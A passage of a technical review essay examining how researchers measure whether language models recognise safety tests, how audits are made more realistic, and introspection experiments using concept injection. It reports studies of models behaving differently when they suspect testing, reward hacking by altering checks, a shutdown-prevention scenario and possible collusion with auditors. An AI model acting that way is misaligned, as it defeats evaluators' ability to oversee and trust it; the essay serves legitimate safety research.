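Ordinary truth probes also failed to distinguish prompting from document training. After either method, probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. Their results matched the answers the model gave without pressure and did not reveal the weakness that appeared when the model was challenged.

A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B used probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes picked out most of the falsehoods, but after the model was trained on generated documents, they missed every falsehood about events after its original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Picking out a falsehood does not show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes partly relied on how normal a statement seemed. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than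 ordinary web text.

The experimenters know which fact they put in, but not whether doing so produced a belief. Smith and colleagues warn that this is as hard to determine for a specially trained model as for an ordinary one. If a model abandons the false law of gravity in a debate, the training may never have produced a belief, or the arguments may have changed one. The comparison between prompting and document training is more informative, because the same challenges to the same facts had different effects under the two methods.

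## Whether a model knows it is being tested

Whether a model believes it is being tested affects how researchers should interpret every other test of that model. Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use, or deployment. If a model can tell tests from deployment and behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, good test results are weak evidence about its behavior in deployment. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

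Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, according to its statement in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Mentions, questions and probes

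The most common measure counts spontaneous mentions of testing. A second language model, the judge, searches the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". The count misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down or that the researchers can't see. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning. The count can also include remarks that don't reflect a belief that the scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues counted even hypothetical mentions, and models often went on to reason as if the scenario were real.

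The result also depends on the judge's instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 score the same responses under two rubrics. One defined each score from 0 to 3 and told the judge to choose the lower score when uncertain. The other asked for a number from 0 to 100 and defined only the endpoints. For a small open model, Olmo3-7B Think, 3.2% of responses scored above zero on the first scale and 57.6% on the second. The researchers read 80 responses from four models that scored 0 on the first scale and at least 75 on the second. Only four explicitly referred to a test. In most of the others, the model was reasoning about its assigned role or instructions, so the 0-to-100 scores were usually wrong for these responses.

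Researchers can also ask the model afterwards, either by adding a question to the end of a conversation or by showing it two transcripts and asking which one came from a test. They can use the same comparison to score a test's realism. Asking can reveal that the model recognized a test without mentioning it. However, the question itself suggests that the conversation might be a test, and the model may work out the answer only when asked. As with ratings of happiness, the answer describes the model's state after the question was asked.

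A "yes" is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model answers "yes" about real conversations. Souly and colleagues checked this using logs of their institute's work with a coding assistant. Models classified the real sessions as tests about as often as simulated sessions on the same tasks. They classified the safety scenarios as tests more often, frequently because the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might be just as likely to classify such a task as a test in real use, in which case its behaviour in the test could still be representative.

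Researchers can train a probe without questioning the model or reading its written reasoning, but they need labeled examples. They can label prompts by whether they came from a benchmark or a real user, but a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes send messages that look like tests. A probe that separates benchmark prompts from user messages may therefore be detecting the style of the text rather than whether the model recognizes a test.

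### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

AISI tested Opus 4.6 before its release and compared it with two earlier models. The table shows the results from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Mentioned a test unprompted | Identified a single test when asked | Picked the test out of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

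Judging by mentions alone, Opus 4.6 seems much less aware of tests than Opus 4.5, but it did better when asked. The two results are compatible, because a model has to recognise a test and then also mention it. If models never mention a test without recognising one,

mention rate = P(recognises) × P(mentions, given that it recognises)

If the third column gives the rate at which each model recognises tests, Opus 4.5 would mention about 88% of the tests it recognises (0.110/0.125) and Opus 4.6 about 5% (0.023/0.455).

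These two numbers are doubtful because the formula needs the rate at which the model recognised tests while it was working. The asked rate instead measures how often it identifies a test when a question directs its attention to a finished conversation. If Opus 4.6 recognised only 5% of the tests while working and identified the rest only when asked, its chance of mentioning a recognised test would be 0.46.

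The asked rate also depends on how readily a model answers "test". Sonnet 4.5 identified more single tests than Opus 4.5, although it was worse at picking the test out of a pair. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, accuracy on pairs rose from 72% to 80%, while the asked rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. In a standard statistical model of such judgments (signal detection with two normal distributions of equal width), the improvement on pairs alone would raise the asked rate only to about 22%. The rest of the rise would come from a greater readiness to answer "test". Knowing how often each model mistook real conversations for tests would help settle this, but AISI's summary in the system card doesn't include those rates.

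The summary also doesn't state whether the mention rate and the asked rate come from the same transcripts. In the earlier study, Souly and colleagues counted mentions in the safety scenarios but asked about several sets of transcripts, including ordinary coding work. They found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, far more than the 11.4% in the system card. Dividing 26.5% by the later asked rate of 15% would give 1.77, but a probability can't exceed 1.

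The software that runs these tests can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, so one scenario can have several branches. Even within one set of scenarios, the count therefore depends on whether researchers use the last branch, any branch or the average. The rate also varies widely between sets of tests. Apollo found high levels of mentions in early versions of the same model that mentioned a test in 2.3% of AISI's interactions.

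The direction of the change is more certain than its size. If the mention rates for the two Opus models are comparable, mentions fell by a factor of almost five. Either Opus 4.6 recognised tests that much less often during the task, even though it got better at recognising them when asked, or it became less likely to mention what it recognised. The second explanation is more plausible.

Anthropic supports it with evidence from activations. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it took activations from 50 random points in each response and fed them to an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. If any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being in a test, the response counted as aware. A very high share of responses did, even among those that never mentioned a test. But checking 50 points raises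 the chance of a false positive. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness at 2% of points, independently, the rule would flag 64% of responses in which the model was unaware of the test.

### Probes and mentions in six open models

Heidari and colleagues compared probes with models' mentions of being tested on individual prompts, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or a real user. They then used the probes to distinguish 100 prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark from 100 messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

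The activations therefore distinguish these two sources, but this is weaker evidence that the models recognise tests, because the sources also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make the probe unlikely to rely on such differences. But the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In the Nemotron model, the standard reading worked only in the earliest layers, where activations are still close to the individual words.

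To measure mentions, the researchers had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and the judge scored the responses from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model.

That figure is less striking than it looks, because mentions were so rare. If only a share p of responses have a score above zero, and nearly all of those have the same score, the rank correlation can't exceed about

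√(3p(1 − p))

When each response counts as a separate case, this limit is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where 5.3% of responses scored above zero, 0.20 for Gemma4-31B, and 0.07 for the Nemotron model. Even a perfect probe would have looked weak on the last two models.

The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below the highest for random directions. In the other two, it was only a little above, at 0.188 against 0.134 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 for Olmo3-7B. Reading the activations at the end of the response, after the model had written any mention, didn't help. The probe was little or no better than chance at predicting which MASK prompts would lead to a mention.

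Yet steering along the probe direction did produce mentions. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the evaluation side, the average judge score rose by up to about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often produced empty text.

A direction can control an output without predicting it if activations normally vary too little along that direction to affect the output. Some of the steering vectors were as large as the average activation, so they may have produced activations that never occur in normal use. The direction may also represent evaluation as a topic. The original prompts used to derive the vector included phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so adding it could make a model write about evaluators without changing its representation of whether it is being tested.

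### A model trained to mark tests

To grade a probe properly, researchers need a label for each prompt that records whether the model recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create these labels through training, much as other researchers implant a known false fact. A model organism is a model trained to have a known property for this kind of check.

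The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 generated documents describing X100, a fictional series of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer as a marker whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen then used the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers therefore trained it further on edited responses that kept the marker and left out this reasoning. The final model mentioned tests in at most 2.5% of its responses on most benchmarks, and in up to 20% on those that measure knowledge and reasoning.

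The marker is still an output, so it needs validating like any other output-based measure. In one check, Donnelly and colleagues told the organism whether it was in an evaluation. In every case, a system prompt also told it that it was an X100 model. The table shows how often it used the marker.

| Prompts | Told nothing about testing | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
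| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The last column is the best evidence for the marker. If the organism had learned only to mark multiple-choice questions, it would have marked MMLU whatever the system prompt said. But the last two columns show only that the organism can apply its rule when it knows the answer, not that the marker reveals a suspicion the organism formed by itself.

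When the researchers told the organism nothing, it mainly marked questions that looked like exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues compared its markers with the original model's remarks about being tested, using 3,176 prompts. The rank correlation was 0.42 for remarks that a question looked like a test question, but −0.09 for remarks that the user was trying to evaluate the model. The marker therefore doesn't track suspicion of the user's intent, which is especially relevant to safety tests. The marker was also rare in tasks that involved using tools, even when the organism knew it was in an evaluation.

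The training may have contributed to this pattern. For the second stage, the researchers kept benchmark responses only if they contained the marker and WildChat responses only if they didn't. They then trained the organism to prefer the marker on benchmark prompts and avoid it on WildChat prompts. The source of a prompt therefore helped determine its label, and the organism could have learned what benchmark questions look like without forming any belief about its situation.

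The marker only partly avoids the circularity. The researchers built all their detection methods on the original model, which almost never produces the marker, so they could not have learned to predict it from that model's outputs. Agreement between a method and the marker would therefore have been good evidence for both, but disagreement is harder to interpret because either could be wrong. Checking the marker against the original model's mentions also relies on the measure that the marker was supposed to improve on. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the organism's awareness is not entirely hidden, since the marker expresses it.

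### Grading the detection methods

Donnelly and colleagues tested three types of method on activations from before the marker appeared:

- Ten linear probes, four built from contrasting prompts and six from reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention a test
- The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely by averaging the effect of the later layers, with 22 ways of scoring words about evaluation and deployment
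- Activation oracles, which answered whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment

All three did best just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUROC there for the best version of each method.

| Prompts | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
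| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked on all four sets, and none was clearly better than chance on Triggers. The researchers picked the best versions using these same results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The BBH scores are also suspect, because whether a prompt starts with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The original model, without the oracle training, reached a median of 0.580 when the researchers picked its best score the same way, so the training added little.

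The lens and the best probe perform better than chance on WildChat, so the activations contain some information about the marker. But because the marker mostly follows exam-like wording, even a perfect score would not have shown that a method could detect suspicion in a realistic safety test.

One of the probes uses 16 prompt pairs from Hua and colleagues, who also supplied the pairs for the probe in Heidari and colleagues' study. As with mentions, the probe's direction affected the marker but could not predict it. On WildChat its AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, but steering along it raised the share of marked answers from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%.

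### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such reasoning had at most small effects on models' answers. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 away from four representations related to testing. Steering away from one of them moderately increased cooperation with harmful requests, but rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. The increase may not occur in real use, because suspecting a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse there too. The blackmail result doesn't show how the model would act without suspicion, since the activation oracle still detected signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of the steered responses.

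## Rewriting a test until the model finds it realistic

If a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, developers have a reason to make their tests look like ordinary use. Many safety tests run on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model, the auditor, works from a short brief to stage a scenario for another model, the target. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, the user's messages and the results of the target's tool calls. A third model then scores the transcript.

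Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, in which another model reads each step the auditor model proposes and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible, for instance because a tool's results contradict earlier ones. The filter is meant to preserve whatever the scenario needs, such as giving the target unusual authority, even though that can also look like a test. On Claude models, the filter and hand-edited briefs together reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expected the models to recognize tests without saying so less often too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Several models also took less initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become easier to miss. Making a test more realistic can therefore change a model's behavior even if the model is just as likely to recognize the test.

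### Comparing tests with genuine conversations

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests when asked to rate one transcript at a time. They therefore use a realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge model, given a test transcript and a genuine one side by side, ranks the test as more realistic.

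Their main experiment gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. In five scenarios, the target had to repair a program but could not honestly pass one of the program's checks. Over 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The rate of reward hacking, which here meant altering the checks instead of repairing the program, did not change significantly. Recognising the test may never have affected this behaviour, or the target may still have recognised it. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

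The win rate also depends on what happens in the scenario. When the judge compared genuine conversations with each other, those with harmful requests usually lost. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding real material left the win rate near zero. A more detailed brief raised it to 15.0%, and real material then added only 4.3 points.

A test that is indistinguishable from real use should win about half of its comparisons with real transcripts, provided the real transcripts are comparable. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, checked this by also comparing real transcripts with each other. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had an auditor continue them towards a chosen situation for up to three exchanges. Ten of the original sessions won 43% of comparisons with other real sessions, and the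 90 continuations built on them won 42%. Audits of the same situations that Petri built from scratch won 29%.

Nobody had revised the continuations to raise their win rates, which makes this a cleaner test than one in which the judge also guides the writing. But the judge read the real opening along with the continuation, and 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions, so the judge may have been responding mostly to the opening.

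### A confused judge gives higher scores

A small experiment in spring 2026 found that the win rate is fragile. It compared each of ten Petri transcripts, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, with ten real conversations. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged every pair three times in each order, or 300 comparisons per scenario.

Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. Researchers can balance the order, as Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, later did, but balancing doesn't remove the whole effect. Suppose a judge ignores the content in a share g of the pairs and simply picks the second transcript, while in the remaining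 pairs the test wins a share w. The balanced win rate is then

W = g/2 + (1 − g)w

Even if the judge is always right when it reads the content (w = 0), the test still wins g/2 of the comparisons. On this simple model, a gap g of 30 to 43 points would add 15 to 22 points to the win rate. Sonnet 4.5's balanced win rates were between 28% and 45%, so around half of those wins could come from position alone.

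The same judges also rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No test transcript scored higher on average than any real one, which would imply a win rate of zero. The experiment covered only two scenarios and two judges from one company, and these separate ratings can be wrong too. Still, a high win rate may mean the test is realistic or the judge is easily confused, so win rates from different judges are hard to compare.

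### The target as critic, selector and judge

Kissane and colleagues improved tests with material from outside the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues also use the model's own opinion of the test, in a method they call critique refinement. Before each step of an audit:

1. The auditor drafts the step, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation, the draft and the brief, and explains how to change the draft so that it would classify it as real use.
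3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target sees both versions and picks the one that looks more like a genuine conversation.

The winning draft can go through further rounds before the target under test sees it, and the target never sees the critiques or the losing drafts. In the main version, four drafts go through two rounds each, and the four winners then compete in a knockout. Each step takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, and an audit costs roughly 18 to 29 times as much as a standard one.

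A copy of the target also judges the finished transcript against 40 genuine ones, half of them coding sessions. The table shows the win rates for up to 149 briefs per model.

| Target and judge | Standard Petri | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target in every role because they want to know what the target itself finds realistic, and another model might look for different signs. They treat the target's spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on recognition, and they think its ability to pick out a test when asked is probably close to an upper bound. A model that cannot find the test even with a genuine conversation beside it is unlikely to find it unprompted.

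### A changed judgement and an unnoticed test

The gains show that the target's answers to a question about realism changed. Ahlqvist and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that their method leads to "less evaluation-aware target models". During an audit, the target is not asked about realism and has no genuine transcript to compare against, so it could miss cues that it finds easily when asked, or detect cues that it would not mention in a critique.

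The method also introduces criterion contamination, because the model whose preferences shape the test supplies the final score. The score could still have failed to improve, because the selection step compares two drafts of one message, while the final step uses a different prompt to compare a whole audit with an unrelated real conversation. Choosing the best of several drafts without critiques barely raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate, whereas 16 rounds of critique raised it from 9% to 34%. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the auditor what the target objected to.

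Optimising against the model's judgement weakens the argument that this judgement is an upper bound. Let a draft's judged realism be J = R + E, where R also affects whether the model notices the test while working, and E matters only when someone asks it to compare transcripts. If R and E are independent and normally distributed, choosing drafts by J raises R by only a fraction of the gain in J:

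gain in R = gain in J × var(R) / (var(R) + var(E))

Half of the gain carries over if the two parts vary equally, but only a tenth does if E accounts for nine-tenths of the variance. Nobody has estimated the fraction that carries over, and critiques could raise or lower it because they change drafts directly instead of choosing among them.

A comparison in the same paper indicates roughly how much selection can inflate a score. The researchers gave the auditor more turns to try several versions of an audit, instead of refining each step, then picked the version with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, that version won 25.8% of the comparisons used to pick it but averaged 17.6% on held-out comparisons. Standard audits won 8.9%. Holding out transcripts removes the effect of lucky comparisons, but not the effect of the judge's habits, because the same model judges both halves.

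To deal with that, Ahlqvist and colleagues swapped judges for two targets on coding tasks. GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. Critique refinement still improved the win rate under both judges, although the win rates themselves changed, so the gains are not specific to one judge. This makes it more likely that the audits became harder for models in general to tell from real use. However, both judges were still asked directly about realism, and they could share assumptions about what a test looks like, just as models from different companies can give the same wrong answers.

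Low win rates are easier to interpret. Copies of Opus 4.8 made 11 choices at every step, favouring whatever looked most real, and the model still identified the finished audit as the test in 93% of pairs. This is good evidence that it can tell the difference when asked.

### Fewer mentions, and different tests

The second measure was how openly the target said it was being tested. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored this from transcripts. Mentions of being tested fell for all four targets, though the effect is less clear for GPT-5.5 because it rarely made them to begin with.

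One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts by hand, almost all without knowing the target or the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.33 lower with critique refinement. The researcher rated only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, and the calculation assumes that the rest contained no mention of a test. This is still the best evidence of a change outside the loop, since the target did not do the rating.

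But the drop in mentions doesn't show that the target stopped recognising tests. In an earlier version of the experiment, 11 rounds of refinement cut Opus 4.7's average score for mentions from 0.19 to under 0.01, but the model still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs when asked. Before refinement, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the audit as more realistic than the genuine conversation in 66% of pairs, yet mentioned tests more than the two larger models did.

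The two measures also diverged when the researchers ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, without critique refinement. On 24 coding briefs, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but left mentions roughly unchanged. In a further experiment on routine coding tasks, with Opus 4.7 as target and judge, this setup won 59.2% of direct comparisons with standard Petri. Against real sessions, however, its win rate was slightly lower than standard Petri's (13.6% compared with 15.8%). If the win rate measured a single quantity, realism, the two comparisons should agree. The difference against real sessions is small, but some individual tasks showed the same pattern.

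Reading the model's activations during the refined audits would help. Anthropic reports that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues used only closed models through their public interfaces, so they had no access to activations. They call measuring evaluation awareness an unsolved problem and acknowledge that the win rate rests on model judgements that no human has validated.

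The behavioural results are also inconclusive. After refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In an appendix, Ahlqvist and colleagues interpret such changes as a sign that evaluation awareness affects audits. But refinement also made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer, and they themselves attribute much of the change to this.

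In one brief, the target is a shopping assistant on an illegal drug marketplace. The standard system prompt states this outright, the user asks for MDMA, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses nine times. In the refined version, the prompt reads like ordinary retail software and the user asks for vendors with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searches and returns a ranked list, then objects one turn later. The standard version made the harm obvious and may also have looked like a test, and either could explain the refusals.

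### When the critic weakens the test

Refinement can make an audit more realistic by removing the thing it was supposed to test. The judges therefore also scored how faithfully the auditor followed its brief. For GPT-5.5, this score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in the main version, a much larger drop than for the other targets.

To find the cause, the researchers took ten briefs especially prone to this problem and used eight rounds of critique. They replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time: the target under test, the selector or the critic. Fidelity to the brief recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques kept to the test's specific aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused to help with high-stakes steps more often than GPT-5.5 did.

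The swap identifies which model made the audits drift from their briefs, but it measured fidelity, not whether the target noticed fewer of the audits. Drift can't explain all of the gains, because win rates still rose in a separate check that kept only briefs on which fidelity had barely fallen.

Giving the target this much influence could also let it collude. A model trying to recognise its tests could leave in a detail that gives the test away, or advise the auditor to drop the most revealing request. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not explore this, but they saw no sign of such reasoning and expect that people could detect it in current models. If a model did collude, a copy of the same model would still be judging the result.

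### Small edits as a sign of machine-written text

Some detectors of machine-written text also rely on a model's rewriting. They ask a model to improve a passage and measure how much it changes. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, describe an earlier detector, RAIDAR, which scores similarity as

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

If a model makes 60 edits to a 600-character passage without changing its length, the similarity is 0.9. With 240 edits, it is 0.6. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human-written text, so a high similarity suggests that a model wrote the passage.

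It would be easy to conclude that the model recognises its own writing and leaves it alone. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, give an explanation that needs no recognition. They treat texts as points in a space and assume that rewriting moves a text x to the nearest point the model would produce, Π(x), then adds a small random variation e:

R(x) = Π(x) + e

If the text is already typical of the model, Π(x) equals x, and the distance between original and rewrite is the size of e. The distance is usually larger for a human text. It therefore measures how close a text is to the model's usual output, and no term in the equation represents a belief about who wrote the text.

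The detectors' errors fit this account. Li and colleagues found that the dividing line between human and machine text varies by subject, and they suggest that legal documents leave little room for rewriting even when people wrote them. A user can defeat RAIDAR by asking for a text that another model would heavily modify. Li and colleagues trained the rewriting model to change human text more and machine text less, and their detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 across 21 subject areas. This score is not circular, because the researchers knew who had written each passage. It shows that the distance indicates authorship, but not that it measures what the model perceives.

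A preference for familiar text could inflate the scores from critique refinement too. About 20% of GPT-5.5's critiques included a complete rewritten message for the auditor to paste, so some of the test might have been in the judge's own words. When the researchers prohibited such rewrites on the ten difficult briefs, the win rate was 10.5%, compared with 8.8% before, so pasted wording apparently did not explain why those audits looked real to GPT-5.5.

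## Reports of states that the experimenter has set

When a model judges a rewritten test to be realistic, researchers have no separate record of whether it noticed that it was being tested while working on it. They can avoid this problem by setting a state themselves and asking the model about it. They know the right answer because they chose it, so they can check the model's report without relying on anything else it generates.

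If an experimenter changes a model's activations but not the text, and the model's answers consistently differ, the change in activations must be the cause. Reading a state from the activations without changing them doesn't rule out the text as the source of the answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers did about as well using only the initial encoding of the input words, so the text was enough to predict the labels that well.

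### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a form of steering called concept injection. To inject "bread", for example, the experimenter:

1. Records the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for the same request about other words.
2. Tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
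3. Asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about, while adding the bread direction to the activations at one layer.
4. Repeats the conversation without adding anything, to count false alarms.

If a is the activation recorded for bread, m is the average for other words and h is the activation during the conversation, the model continues its computation with

h′ = h + α(a − m)

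where α is the strength of the injection.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, they never reported an injection.

The 20% is a best case, because it comes from the most effective layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model) and injection strength. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model answers "yes" on 20% of those and 3% of the others. A "yes" would be right 87% of the time, but after a "no", the chance of an injection would still be 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

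### Why the "yes" has to come first

Steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread, so when asked what it is thinking about, it may answer "bread" without having recognised anything. It could then read its own odd answer and conclude that somebody had interfered, as any reader of the transcript could. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought, mentioned amphitheatres, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Lindsey does not count such cases as detections.

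An immediate "yes" is better evidence, because the direction for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". The same directions did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which suggests that injections don't make "yes" more likely in general. A steered model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

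Explaining the set-up to the model seems to matter, though. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Newer models and supplied answers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected a concept only during the user's message, the model named it in most trials.

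*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used the same kind of opening with Mamba-3 and Nemotron. It reports that Mamba-3 named the injected concept in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99, but cautions that this does not establish spontaneous detection. In both experiments the researchers supplied the "yes", so the results can't show whether these models would detect more injections than Opus 4.1 did.

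### Replications in open models

Three groups have repeated the full test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts and concentrated on Gemma 3 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that also process images, and asked each one what it saw and whether it detected a thought.

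| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, blank image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Lederman and Mahowald's figures exclude incoherent answers and are for the best layer, which for Qwen differs between the two columns. The two results for Gemma show how much the prompt and the injection's strength and position matter.

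In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided using another model as judge. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and asked the model for that word's label or "none". They scored only the first word-piece of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. Three smaller models picked the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected as easy to locate. The weakest of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, also reported a position in 37% of runs without an injection.

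### From a disturbance to a report

Macar and colleagues found that one group of Gemma's internal features promotes "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the first group, which allows a "yes". Zou and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads. One small set influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position. When the researchers combined head outputs from injections at two positions, the model usually reported the position from the injection that supplied the outputs of the position-selecting heads.

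The default "no" seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, became able to tell the two kinds of trial apart after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses.

Training can also hide detections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts. If so, training caused many of its earlier denials, even though its activations contained evidence of the injection.

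### The same injection under different prompts

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier exchange and stopped the injection before asking about them, so the model could use only what remained in its stored activations. When the model was asked a plain question, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After it read a document explaining how introspection might work, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

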